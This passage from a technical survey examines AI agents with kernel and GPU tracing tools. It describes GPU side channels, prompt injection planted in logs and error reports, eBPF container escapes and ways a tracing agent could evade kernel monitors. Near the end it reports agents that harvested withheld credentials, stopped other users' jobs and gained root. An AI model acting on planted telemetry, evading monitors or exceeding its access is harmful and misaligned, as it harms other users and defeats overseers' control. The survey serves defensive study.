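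A language model's GPU activity can also reveal what its users write. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, chosen according to the text. On an NVIDIA A6000, the researchers used NVIDIA's profiling software to count the threads each expert used, and these counts matched the number of tokens the expert received.

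The attacker first learns how the experts' activity relates to text by running the same openly available model on known text. Ding and colleagues used 8,000 such examples, then tested whether the activity revealed which of 116 illnesses appeared in a synthetic health record. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the attack identified the correct illness in 99.9% of short records that followed a known template and 56.5% of those written as free text, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. A separate timing attack on the GPU's memory system revealed which experts the model used for each token of its response, and the researchers report recovering 92.8% of those tokens correctly.

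These figures are best cases for an attacker who knows the model and often the template. The required privileges are also less clear than Ding and colleagues suggest. They write that NVIDIA's profiling software does not need root, but NVIDIA states on its own page that current drivers can deny the counters to ordinary users. Both can be true, since a user may be able to start the software without being allowed to read every measurement. A program sets the number of threads when it launches a GPU computation, so even without hardware counters, an eBPF tracer on the CUDA library could read that number from the launch call.

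### Power, temperature and memory readings

The readings from gpu-mcp-server are much coarser than counters, and ordinary accounts can normally get them. Two recent studies differ on how private such readings are.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine NVML readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They wanted to help a regulator or cloud company detect whether a GPU is training a machine-learning model. Across nine GPU models and 1,404 runs, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. Disguising the training lowered accuracy on the hardest cases to between 43% and 87%.

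Rahman and Tajdari call these readings privacy-preserving because they measure the physical effects of computation and give no access to a model's weights, training data or settings. This is a fair description of how the readings are collected, but someone might still be able to infer private details from them.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) inferred details about language models from GPU power and temperature alone. They ran the models on an NVIDIA A40 and took about seven readings a second for two minutes with `nvidia-smi`, a standard command that needs no root access. A classifier then identified which of four families a model belonged to with an average accuracy of 89%. Within one family, it always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer that relate words to one another. The average accuracy for model families was still 89.25%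 when another job was running on the GPU.

These percentages come from favorable test conditions. The classifier chose among eight known models, and it had only four options when it scored perfectly on attention heads. The researchers also let the GPU cool to a fixed temperature between runs. Someone facing an unfamiliar model on a busy server would have neither advantage.

The paper's most worrying scenario involves Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA uses to divide one GPU among several customers. Each customer gets separate memory and processing units, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole GPU. The A40 doesn't support MIG, so the experiments don't directly test an attack from one partition on another. However, according to gpu-mcp-server's documentation, each partition appears as a separate device with the parent GPU's temperature, power and data traffic, so an agent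 that asks about its own user's partition receives readings that other customers' work has affected.

An agent would have difficulty reproducing *Energon* by calling a tool repeatedly. Two minutes at seven readings a second is 840 readings, and each call to gpu-mcp-server returns the state at only one moment and may take seconds. An agent that can also run scripts could collect the readings easily. Detecting only whether a GPU is training a model takes far fewer readings, going by Rahman and Tajdari's five-second result, but someone would still have to supply a trained classifier.

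NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that telemetry should be disabled in more security-sensitive uses, including MIG, and that it was cautious about exposing more. The researchers propose restricting the sensors to administrators and giving ordinary users only figures such as utilisation and memory use. That would block the power and temperature attack, but ordinary users could still read memory use, which was one of the three sources of leakage in *Rendered Insecure*.

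Timing can reveal information about a model's answers even if every monitoring tool is removed. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attack from a program that shares only the host's memory system with the victim. The program measures how long a language model spends generating an answer and uses this to estimate the answer's length. If the model refuses forbidden requests with a short message, the attacker can also infer that someone made such a request. This inference fails for models that answer these requests at full length.

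### Traces of GPU calls

A trace of a program's calls to its GPU software often directly contains the facts that an attacker had to infer, with some rate of error, in all the attacks so far.

*ProfInfer* (2026) is a performance tool for llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. It attaches eBPF probes to functions inside llama.cpp and reads their arguments, which include the type of each mathematical operation and details of its input and output data. An observer with such a trace can list the model's operations in order without training a classifier on power readings.

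The debugging tool in *Kerncap* (2026) does something similar on AMD's GPUs. It intercepts calls to the GPU software and recovers the names of the computations, the types of their arguments and the sizes of the memory blocks they use. For programs written in Triton, a language for GPU programming, it also recovers settings fixed at compile time. *ProfInfer* and *Kerncap* are both meant for developers who need these details to find faults in their own software, and neither presents this as an attack.

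Ingero's CUDA traces fall between the two kinds of evidence. They record the order, duration and size of GPU operations, along with the Python code that started each one. A line such as `forward() at train.py:142` discloses little by itself, but many functions have descriptive names, and the full chain of calls can show how a model is built. Ingero's developers warn of this risk but have published no test of how much of a model's architecture someone could reconstruct, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with those for counters and power readings.

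The table sets out what each kind of measurement has been shown to reveal.

| Measurement | Who can normally take it | What researchers obtained | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing alone | Anyone whose program shares the right hardware | Length of a model's answer; whether it refused | The attacker calibrates on the same model, and refusals are short |
| NVML readings | Any account on the machine | Training or other work, 98.2% (Rahman and Tajdari); model family, 89% (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Training examples from similar GPUs or known models |
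| Performance counters | Administrators and processes with CAP_PERFMON, unless someone lifts the restriction | Which of 18 applications was running, F1 up to 97.78% (Zhang and colleagues); illness in a health record, up to 99.9% (Ding and colleagues) | Older GPUs in the first case; a known model and template in the second |
| Traces of GPU calls | Root, processes with tracing capabilities, or the program's own user | Names, types and order of operations, read directly | The tracer supports the software in use |

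For an administrator, the last row differs from the others in how easily the data can be interpreted. A GPU reading reveals something only if someone has the motive and skill to analyse it, whereas a call trace is readable as it stands. Language models are good at this sort of reading.

### Whether operators could always see this

A sceptic might reply that none of this is new. Anyone with root on a server could already read its memory, log its DNS lookups and place a probe on its encryption library. Companies that use an outside monitoring service already send it large amounts of telemetry. If users accept this, it isn't obvious why a language model should alarm them.

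Connecting an agent doesn't give the collector any power that an administrator with the same privileges lacked. Root could already read the password in the `mysqldump` command before anyone installed an MCP server. An agent may even improve accountability in one respect, because its application can record every tool call, whereas nobody can later establish which lines of a log a human administrator looked at.

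The reply mostly doesn't apply to GPU side channels, because the observer in *NVBleed* and in *Energon*'s scenario is another customer rather than the operator, and those customers were never supposed to see each other's work.

On the host, three things change when an agent becomes the reader.

An engineer investigating a slow server filters a trace first and reads perhaps a few dozen lines. An agent can read thousands of unfiltered lines. Ingero's SQL tool returns up to 10,000 rows at a time, and Grafana offers a simplified trace format so that agents can process larger traces in one conversation. An agent therefore copies more of the trace, most of it irrelevant to the question. An engineer who comes across a password might recognise it and stop, while an agent may copy it with everything else. In some reported cases, agents have gone looking for credentials themselves.

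When an agent runs on a hosted model, every tool result goes to the model's provider. Data read with root access used to stay on the server unless the administrator moved it. Companies that use an outside monitoring service already send data elsewhere, but usually only chosen metrics and logs, under a contract written for that purpose. An agent that writes its own tracing scripts decides during the incident what to collect, so nobody can review the list of exported data beforehand. Redaction or a local model can reduce this exposure, but the answers will be somewhat worse.

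Reading raw traces used to require both root access and the skill to interpret them. An agent can remove both requirements for anyone allowed to talk to it. Suppose a company gives its support staff an agent with host-wide tracing so that they can find out why a customer's job is slow. A support worker could then ask which websites a colleague's programs had contacted that morning and get an answer, even without an account on the server or any knowledge of DNS.

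A company can treat such a question as misconduct, just as it would if an administrator had examined the same lookups by hand. But it used to have to trust only a few administrators it knew by name, and now it has to trust everyone who can use the agent. It may also have to trust people who aren't listed as users, because anyone who can get text into the telemetry may be able to influence the agent's next queries.

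## Instructions hidden in telemetry

Some of the text in a server's telemetry comes from people who have no account there. A visitor to a website chooses the address the browser requests, and the web server writes that address in its log. If an agent reads the log to find a fault, the visitor's text enters the model's input alongside the engineer's question. Outsiders can therefore use telemetry for prompt injection without breaking into the server.

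### Who writes each field

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for agents that investigate intrusions, assumes that attackers can insert text word for word into the logs. For example, whoever requests a file from cloud storage supplies its name, and an accurate log has to record that name as sent.

Kernel traces can record outsiders' text too. For example, a website might run a separate program to shrink each photo that visitors upload. If the site keeps the visitor's file name, the name becomes one of the program's arguments, and a trace of `sys_enter_execve` records it. Someone with an ordinary account or a container on the same host can directly run programs with arguments of their choosing.

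| Field | Who can choose its text | Room for an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Requested web address, browser identification string | Anyone who can reach the site | Usually thousands of characters |
| Host name in a DNS lookup | Anyone who can make a program look up a name | About 250 characters, normally without spaces |
| File name | Anyone who can upload or create a file | Usually 255 bytes |
| Program arguments | Anyone who can start a program, or whose text one program passes to another | Many thousands of characters, though tracing tools often cut them short |
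| Process name | Anyone who can start a program | 15 characters |
| Event times, process numbers, return codes of system calls | Nobody, because the kernel sets them | None |

The kernel stores a process's name in 16 bytes, one of which marks the end. Most instructions don't fit in that space, so giving a model a count of events by process name is safer than giving it a list of full command lines. An attacker could split an instruction across several process names, but the agent would have to read them in the right order.

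Outsiders can't insert sentences into numeric fields such as times and return codes, but they can influence the values. For example, someone who requests hundreds of missing pages causes a real rise in errors, and the accurate error count can then support a false explanation.

GPU temperature and power readings are also just numbers, but the names of processes, Python files and functions in a GPU trace come from whoever wrote or started the program, who may be another customer if the GPU is shared. The captured contents of encrypted connections leave the most room for hidden instructions, since they can include whole messages from strangers.

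### How the attack works

1. The outsider does something that the system will record. Failed requests work well because error logs often include the input that caused the error.
2. The server or collector stores the outsider's text among genuine records.
3. An alert, a schedule or an engineer's question starts the agent, which reads recent records. An outsider can often set off the alert by causing enough errors.
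4. The model accepts the planted text as evidence or advice, and the agent recommends the attacker's chosen action or carries it out with its own privileges.

This makes the agent a confused deputy. The planted text doesn't have to look like an order. In the main study of these attacks, the successful text gave a false explanation of the error and a plausible fix.

### AIOpsDoom

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., 2025) presents AIOpsDoom, a tool that automates the attack. (AIOps is the industry's term for using AI to run computer systems.) The tool explores a site's public pages, then sends faulty requests with its text in the fields it can change. It needs no privileged access or knowledge of the agent. On one test site, 120 requests left planted text in 29 records.

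The researchers attacked three applications from the AIOpsLab benchmark: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read logs, metrics and traces and run shell commands. The attacker tried to make the agent add a malicious software source, return to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times and report an average success rate of 90%.

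The attack's success depended partly on where the attacker's text could appear. The success rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel site, although Pasquini and colleagues count 13 failures in the hotel site's 60 runs, which would make its rate 78%. On the hotel site, the text could appear only in recorded web addresses, where the standard encoding of spaces and punctuation garbled it. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, but it still worked against GPT-4.1 in 84% of runs.

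The researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten well-known prompt-injection phrases for overriding a model's instructions. None worked, even in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of these runs. Two prompt-injection detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, missed every false diagnosis, and a third caught 15%. Pasquini and colleagues attribute these misses to the difference in meaning between a false diagnosis and a standard injection.

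The 90% figure counts repairs that the agent proposed, whether or not anyone carried them out. An engineer reviewing a proposal might have rejected it, but agents sometimes made the false explanation more convincing by adding accurate details, such as the exact version of the web server. The applications also had no real faults, so the agent had only the attacker's errors to explain. A real fault might have drawn its attention away from them.

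### Tests on other models and tasks

More recent models vary widely in how often they follow hidden instructions. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs, error reports and similar records, then gave eight models tools that recorded commands without running them. Across 160 trials per model, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command 86.2% of the time, GPT-4o 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never.

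The planted text still affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, which issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials but none when the logs were harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of trials with harmless logs, which suggests a general tendency to make repairs more than an effect of the attack.

Shah also tested instructing the models to investigate and report without carrying out any fixes. Seven of the eight models then issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. With this instruction, the operator loses automatic repair but still gets the diagnosis. Detectors again did badly, with Microsoft's flagging one of the 32 attacks and Google's flagging none, although both recognised the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log formatting.

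An agent that can't act may still wrongly report that a system is safe. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to assess synthetic security logs without giving it any tools. When the logs included a forged note from someone in authority, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries as harmless. When it summarized logs containing text that imitated their structure, it omitted or played down the attack in 96% of cases. An intruder whose program appears in a kernel trace might similarly use the program's arguments to present it as routine maintenance.

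Pandey and Bhujang tried marking the fields as untrusted data, filtering suspicious words and limiting the model to fixed answers. The best of these defences lowered the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%, but the attack that imitated log structure still distorted 38% of summaries. Limiting the model to fixed answers also removes the explanation that makes a summary useful to an engineer. The study covers one small model, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

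### Cases in real products

Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for Google Cloud customers, can summarise log entries. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an attacker could put instructions in the browser identification string of a web request, which the customer's log then stored. When the customer asked about the log, Gemini processed the instructions and could show a phishing link. The customer would see the planted text only by opening additional details. Tenable warned that an attacker might also be able to misuse Gemini's connections to other services.

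Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that the problem was fixed. Log summaries no longer contain clickable links, which makes phishing harder. But Tenable describes no change to how the model reads log text, so planted text might still distort a summary.

A similar flaw in OpenClaw became public in February 2026. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), older versions copied parts of incoming connection requests into their logs without cleaning them or limiting their length, so anyone who could reach the program over the network could add text to the logs without authenticating. OpenClaw may read those logs when a user asks it to troubleshoot a problem. In a test by Eye Security, which found the flaw, the attack failed because OpenClaw noticed the planted text and raised an alert. The developers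 have since fixed the logging.

The 2026 case closest to a tracing server involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. Many websites include a public Sentry credential in their pages so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and an attacker can copy it to send a false one. In the attack described in Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, a developer asks a coding agent to fix open errors, and the agent fetches the false report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer. Tenet Security, which demonstrated the attack, claims a success rate of 85%, according to Pinggy (2026).

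### Whether the results apply to kernel and GPU traces

None of these studies or cases involved kernel or GPU traces, so their results apply to tracing only by analogy with logs and error reports. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) makes a similar point about the wider field. AIOpsDoom tests manipulated telemetry directly, while much of the other evidence comes from agents that do different work.

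Success rates may be lower with kernel traces. Many fields are short, and garbled text was less persuasive on the hotel site. A busy host also produces many events that an outsider can't influence. On AIOpsDoom's online shop, the agent was less likely to come across the planted text when such records made up a larger share.

A trace of the whole host covers every container, so a visitor to one team's website could get instructions to an agent that is investigating another team's database. Agents also tend to look for failures, which outsiders can cause deliberately.

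The survey recommends cross-checking claims against independent measurements. One way to check a suspicious explanation is to use the fields that the kernel sets. For example, if a log entry gives a missing file as the cause of an error, a trace of failed system calls can show whether any program tried to open that file. This check exposes an invented error, but it doesn't expose a false explanation of a real error, which is what AIOpsDoom supplies.

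### Replacing outsiders' text with placeholders

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the model sees it. During setup, it sends a unique marker string through every input it can find in the application and searches the telemetry for that string. A language model then writes a template for each kind of record that contains the marker. When the agent later asks for telemetry, AIOpsShield uses the templates to replace outsiders' text with labels such as `User#12`. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when many errors came from one user.

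Every AIOpsDoom attack failed against AIOpsShield. The test favoured the defence, because AIOpsShield looks for vulnerable fields with the same software that the attack uses to explore and send requests. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who found a field the setup had missed could still get text through.

They also checked whether the missing text made diagnosis harder. An agent completed 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. But it failed five of the 12 tasks every time, with or without the defence, so those tasks couldn't reveal any loss. All 12 tasks involved two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and an agent can find either without reading anything an outsider wrote.

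Placeholders hinder diagnosis more when the text they replace causes the fault. In Ingero's vLLM case, one request with unusual settings blocked all the others. If placeholders hid those settings, an agent might see that the same request preceded every stall but not what was unusual about it. AIOpsShield leaves the original records unchanged, so an engineer could look up the request, though that would take time during an outage.

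The loss could be greater for kernel traces, because the names are often the information the agent needs. A list of slow DNS lookups is of little use if labels replace all the host names. An administrator could leave the paths of installed programs intact and replace only their arguments, which would also keep the `mysqldump` password from the earlier example out of the model's input. But the trace would then show that `tar` was running and not that it was copying all of `/home`, which may be why the disk is busy.

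The fields to replace should be easier to find in one respect, because a kernel tracepoint has a fixed set of fields and no experiment is needed to learn that arguments contain other people's text. But AIOpsShield's search through a website's inputs would miss text from other accounts and containers on the host.

### Tracking which data influenced which action

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, use placeholders differently, dividing the agent into a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent receives the user's request and has the user's privileges, but it sees only an identifier in place of each piece of untrusted data. The untrusted agent reads the data and, by default, has no tools. Its answers also reach the trusted agent as identifiers.

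Suppose `dana` asks such an agent to find the job that is filling the disk and stop it. The untrusted agent reads the trace and picks a process. When the trusted agent tries to use that answer in a command, the software shows `dana` the actual value and where it came from, and asks for permission. A fixed rule triggers this alert whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, so planted text can't suppress it. The text could still lead the untrusted agent to pick the wrong process, and `dana` might approve the choice.

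In tests with four models, no attack succeeded against this design, while attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded in 39% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. One benchmark hid the attacker's text in file names, folder names and file contents, which is the closest any of these studies came to the text in a kernel trace. Judging by the reported percentages, though, that benchmark had only 19 tasks. Kim and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped whenever the software raised an alert, because the user could then refuse, but an engineer in a hurry might not refuse.

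The design also made the agent less capable. In the main comparison, it completed 62% of tasks on one benchmark and 68% on the other, compared with 81% and 89% for the ordinary agent. Most of the lost tasks failed because the model misused the identifiers or asked the untrusted agent badly framed questions. Tasks took 63% longer on the first benchmark and more than three times as long on the second. Users saw 1 to 1.5 alerts per task, still fewer than if they had approved every tool call.

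The loss in diagnosis may be larger, because each finding in an investigation determines what to examine next. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defences based on policies or expected behaviour don't generalise easily to such open-ended work. In Kim and colleagues' design, the trusted agent needs the user's approval before it can read untrusted text and use it to decide its next step. A twenty-step investigation could need many approvals, and each time an engineer would have to judge text that might be false.

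The design lets developers classify data by its source, so the developer of a tracing server could reduce the number of alerts by marking kernel-set fields as trusted. The trusted agent could then follow a delay from one process number to another, and would need permission only when its next step depended on a name or an argument. Kim and colleagues did not test their design on telemetry, so it is unknown how many faults an agent could diagnose this way.

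## Whether the agent stays inside its container

Engineers often run an agent in a container so that a mistake, or an instruction hidden in a log, can damage only what is inside. This relies on containment, which means that the agent's effects and knowledge stay within its assigned environment. An agent breaks containment if it stops a program in another container, or even if it only reads that program's passwords.

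Tracing makes an agent harder to contain because a tracer often needs data from outside the container to be useful. If `dana`'s web server is slow because another team's backup is using the disk, an agent that sees only the web server's container may never find the cause.

### What a tracing container leaves open

The kernel isolates a container by restricting its processes. Namespaces give them their own process list, control groups cap their use of processors and memory, and a filter blocks some system calls. These restrictions don't apply to an eBPF tracing program, because it runs inside the shared kernel rather than as a process in the container.

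*Cross Container Attacks* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing programs loaded from inside a container could observe processes in other containers and on the host. eBPF networking programs could attach only to the container's own network interfaces. Linux gives each container separate network interfaces, but the whole machine shares one set of kernel probes.

A collector that runs in a container usually needs the administrator to remove other restrictions too. Ingero's instructions for Docker, a widely used program for running containers, call for two options and three shared folders:

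| Setting | What the container gains |
|---|---|
| `--privileged` | Every capability and the host's devices, without Docker's usual system-call filter |
| `--pid=host` | The host's list of processes, including those in other containers |
| `/sys/kernel/debug` | The kernel's debugging files, which the container can also change |
| `/sys/kernel/btf` | Descriptions of the kernel's data structures, read-only |
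| `/var/lib/ingero` | A folder on the host for the database of recorded events |

The container still keeps Ingero's own files and network settings separate from the host's, which makes installation easier. But anyone who takes control of the container can effectively control the host. This arrangement is common, and according to Ingero's README, the monitoring tools Falco and Tetragon also use it.

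The README describes a narrower alternative to `--privileged` that grants only CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON and CAP_SYS_ADMIN. This is a modest improvement, since CAP_SYS_ADMIN is nearly as broad as root. Elsewhere it lists only CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON as requirements, so an administrator could test whether tracing works without CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

Ingero's `explain` and `query` commands can run in a second container that has only the database folder and no special privileges. An agent confined to that container can't load a probe or stop another team's program. It can still learn about the rest of the host, because the database contains events from outside the container. The README's example also lets this container write to the folder, so an agent with a shell there could alter or delete earlier recordings.

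eunomia-bpf recommends Docker as one way to isolate MCPtrace from the host, with "appropriate capabilities". Docker can separate the server's files from the host's, but MCPtrace exists to trace the host's kernel, and the capabilities it needs for that remove much of the isolation.

### Attacks from one container on another

Using valid eBPF programs in a container with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, He et al. (2023) could read other containers' data and stop their processes. They could also escape the container by taking control of a privileged process on the host. These attacks did not require a kernel bug, which had been security researchers' main worry about eBPF in containers.

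The researchers then examined 24 online services that run customers' code. The 13 that compiled or tested software all blocked eBPF. Of the 11 that offered programming notebooks and courses, five allowed it, and the researchers escaped the container on all five. On two of those five, customers shared a kernel, so an attacker could have reached other customers' containers. The other three gave each customer a separate virtual machine, so an escape reached only the rest of that customer's own machine.

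Three of the five services restricted eBPF after the researchers reported the problem, as did Google Cloud Shell, which the researchers had also compromised. Google Colab and JetBrains Datalore made no change, because their security designs already assumed that a customer might control the whole virtual machine.

An attacker who escaped a container could also reach other machines. On the standard Kubernetes clusters of Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba, some built-in components had permission to change containers across the cluster. If the attacker's machine ran one of these components, the attacker could use its permissions on other machines. The three companies confirmed the problem and planned to remove the components with excessive permissions. Google's standard cluster had no component that the researchers could use this way.

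He et al. also checked how often developers tell users to run containers with enough privilege for these attacks. They found such instructions in 2.56% of 343,068 documented projects on Docker Hub, a public library of container software. Most of the projects with these instructions either asked for `--privileged` or gave the container access to Docker's controls, which it could use to start a privileged container. The data is from 2020 and counts instructions, so it doesn't show how many containers ran this way.

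The findings about specific services are now mostly out of date, but the underlying weakness remains. The researchers assumed that an attacker would have CAP_SYS_ADMIN, because few containers then used the newer, narrower capabilities. They noted that two of these, CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON, would together still be enough to steal information and stop processes. In 2024, Linux 6.9 added tokens that an administrator can use to allow a container to run chosen kinds of eBPF program, but a token can't restrict a tracing program to the processes in that container.

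AI agents have made one step of the attack easier. In 2023, an attacker had to find a container with tracing privileges and then run their own code in it. With MCPtrace or ebpf-mcp, they might only need to influence the code the agent writes.

### Effects on the whole host

Administrators usually limit a container's processor time so that it can't slow other containers, but this limit misses much of the processor time that tracing uses. The kernel counts an eBPF program's running time against whichever process triggered the probe. If an agent traces every opened file from a container limited to half a processor core, the limit covers reading and formatting the results, but the probe's running time counts against the other containers when they open files.

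Ingero's developers report that their probes slow GPU programs by less than 2%, and they measured slowdowns of 0.4% to 1.7% on several NVIDIA GPU models. A 1.7% slowdown would add about ten minutes to a ten-hour training run. The developers took these measurements themselves, using a fixed set of probes, so the results are no guide to how much a script written by an agent during an incident would slow a program.

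eunomia-bpf recommends adding the processor and memory limits that MCPtrace lacks, along with a limit on how often each client can run traces and alerts for unusual load. A processor quota on the server would have the gap described above. Limiting the number of traces would help more, because MCPtrace's 60-second timeout applies to each script separately, and an agent that gets an unclear result may start another one straight away. A memory quota also works fairly well, since recent kernels count the memory in eBPF maps against the container that created them.

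Some tracing programs outlast the session that started them. The kernel normally removes an eBPF program when the process that loaded it ends. Pinning prevents this by giving the program, or its attachment to a probe, a name in a special file system. Engineers use pinning, for example, to let a monitoring tool restart without missing events.

A tracer that an agent leaves pinned and attached can keep running until someone removes it or the machine restarts. During that time it slows the events it traces and may still collect data. Deleting the agent's container normally cleans up after the agent, but it doesn't remove a tracer pinned in the host's file system. The administrator has to look for the tracer separately, for instance with `bpftool`, a standard tool that lists the eBPF programs loaded on a machine.

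### Monitoring an agent that can trace

An agent's own log is an incomplete record of what it did. One logged command can start a script, which starts other programs that don't appear in the log. The security company Sysdig has seen about seven processes run for each action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Several developers have therefore built monitors that watch agents from the kernel.

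Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a monitor that uses eBPF to follow an agent's influence through processes and files. It marks the agent's process and spreads the marker by four rules:

- A new process inherits the marker of the process that started it.
- A file gets the marker when a marked process writes to it.
- An unmarked process gets the marker when it reads a marked file.
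- When a marked process ends, its parent gets the marker.

An agent might save a script that a scheduled job runs an hour later. The agent's log would end with the saved file, but the monitor Agent-Warden would connect the job to the agent. In a controlled test with a file passed between processes, Agent-Warden recovered a chain of events missing from the application's log. It slowed the tested programs by 0.2% to 3.5%. Its marker shows only that the agent may have influenced a process, because its rules deliberately include some doubtful connections.

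Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges, and they trust the kernel, its eBPF system and the program that loads the monitor. These assumptions are reasonable for a coding agent running under an ordinary account, but doubtful for an agent whose MCP server loads eBPF programs on request, because that agent can direct a process that has kernel-level privileges.

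A tracing agent could evade Agent-Warden without attacking it. The monitor tracks when processes start and end and when they use ordinary files. If a tracer copies a password out of another program's memory and returns it through an eBPF map, none of the four rules applies.

Tracing privileges can also let an agent interfere with the monitor itself. Yi He and colleagues concluded that security tools can't defend against eBPF programs with the same level of privilege, because those programs can disrupt how the tools collect and deliver records. In their tests of four cloud companies' security services, only Alibaba's warned that a suspicious eBPF program had started. None detected the program's interference with processes outside its container, although some raised alerts about the attacker's later actions. An agent can also disrupt a monitor by accident if it reads events from a buffer that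 the monitor depends on.

The tracing server therefore determines how far an administrator can rely on the monitor. An agent that only queries Ingero's database can't influence what runs in the kernel. Inspektor Gadget's prepared programs are also fairly safe in this respect, if the agent can't install others. ebpf-mcp accepts compiled programs, so the administrator can't assume that the monitor's records are complete.

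Sysdig claims that its AI Defense product keeps a kernel-level record that a rogue agent "cannot tamper with". This is plausible for an agent with ordinary privileges, but Sysdig's announcement doesn't mention agents that can load their own eBPF programs. A customer running such agents would need to ask how the product protects its record from them.

### What kernel records reveal

King and colleagues compared kernel records with agents' own logs as sources of evidence. They recorded 4,047 sessions, some harmless and others involving one of 17 kinds of attack. In each session, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in a new container while strace, a standard tool for recording system calls, captured about 3,500 events. The researchers also saved the agent's transcript and the list of tools available to it.

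Ten detectors, ranging from simple statistical models to language models, tried to identify the malicious sessions in this material from the application evidence (the transcript and tool list), the system calls, or both. The scores below are averages across the detectors. A score is the probability that a detector rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

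| Type of attack | Application evidence | Kernel evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Injecting shell commands | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Injecting text through retrieved documents | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

Kernel evidence helped most when a tampered tool did something that never appeared in the transcript, such as reading a credential and writing it to a log. It added little when the attack changed only text. A retrieved document that misleads the agent may cause no unusual system calls, leaving a kernel record much like that of a harmless session. The audit-log result is less certain than the others because it comes from only 11 malicious sessions.

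The detectors also had to recognise attack types missing from their training examples. Seven of the ten did best with both kinds of evidence. The highest score, 0.922, came from a small language model trained on kernel evidence alone. Falco's standard rules, written for ordinary servers, scored 0.572, only slightly better than guessing.

These results may not carry over to an agent with tracing tools. King and colleagues recorded only the system calls of processes inside the agent's container. Such a record could show that a process had loaded an eBPF program, but not what the program then copied inside the kernel. The recording tool ran in the same container as the agent, and the researchers assumed that the agent would not interfere with it. They excluded deliberate tampering and container escapes from the study.

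A tracing agent's harmless work would also look different from the harmless sessions in the study. When the researchers switched to another model and agent program, one detector's score fell to 0.662. It had relied on counting temporary files, which the original program always created and the new one often didn't. An administrator would probably need to retrain the detectors on examples of normal tracing work.

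### Agents that exceeded their limits

AI developers have published several accounts of agents exceeding the access they were given. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes earlier versions that searched for credentials in `/proc`, the directory where Linux publishes information about running processes. In several cases, the model inspected the memory of running processes and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and source code. In one case, it altered a running MCP server to try to change where the server sent data.

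An agent can do widespread damage while carrying out a legitimate request. In another incident, a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation, and it stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. It is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Its monitoring also produced some estimates of frequency:

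| Behaviour | How often | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | Less than 0.01% | Model responses in monitored internal use |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% | Model responses in monitored internal use |
| Gaining wider access after being blocked | About 0.2% | Training episodes |
| Trying to get past network restrictions | About 0.05%, with 0.01% successful | Training episodes |

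The figures for single responses understate the risk over a whole investigation, which may take dozens of responses. The rate could also be higher for agents that diagnose faults. According to Anthropic, attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked access it needed, or when an outage or bug blocked its task. An agent investigating a broken server will often face both conditions.

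Anthropic says the final version is much improved, though the behaviour has not completely disappeared. Anthropic spent 24 hours safety-testing the first deployable version before allowing its use in agent tools, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A short test without incident therefore doesn't prove that an agent will respect its limits.

The largest reported case was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, two of the agents independently gained root access to the virtual machines containing their test environments.

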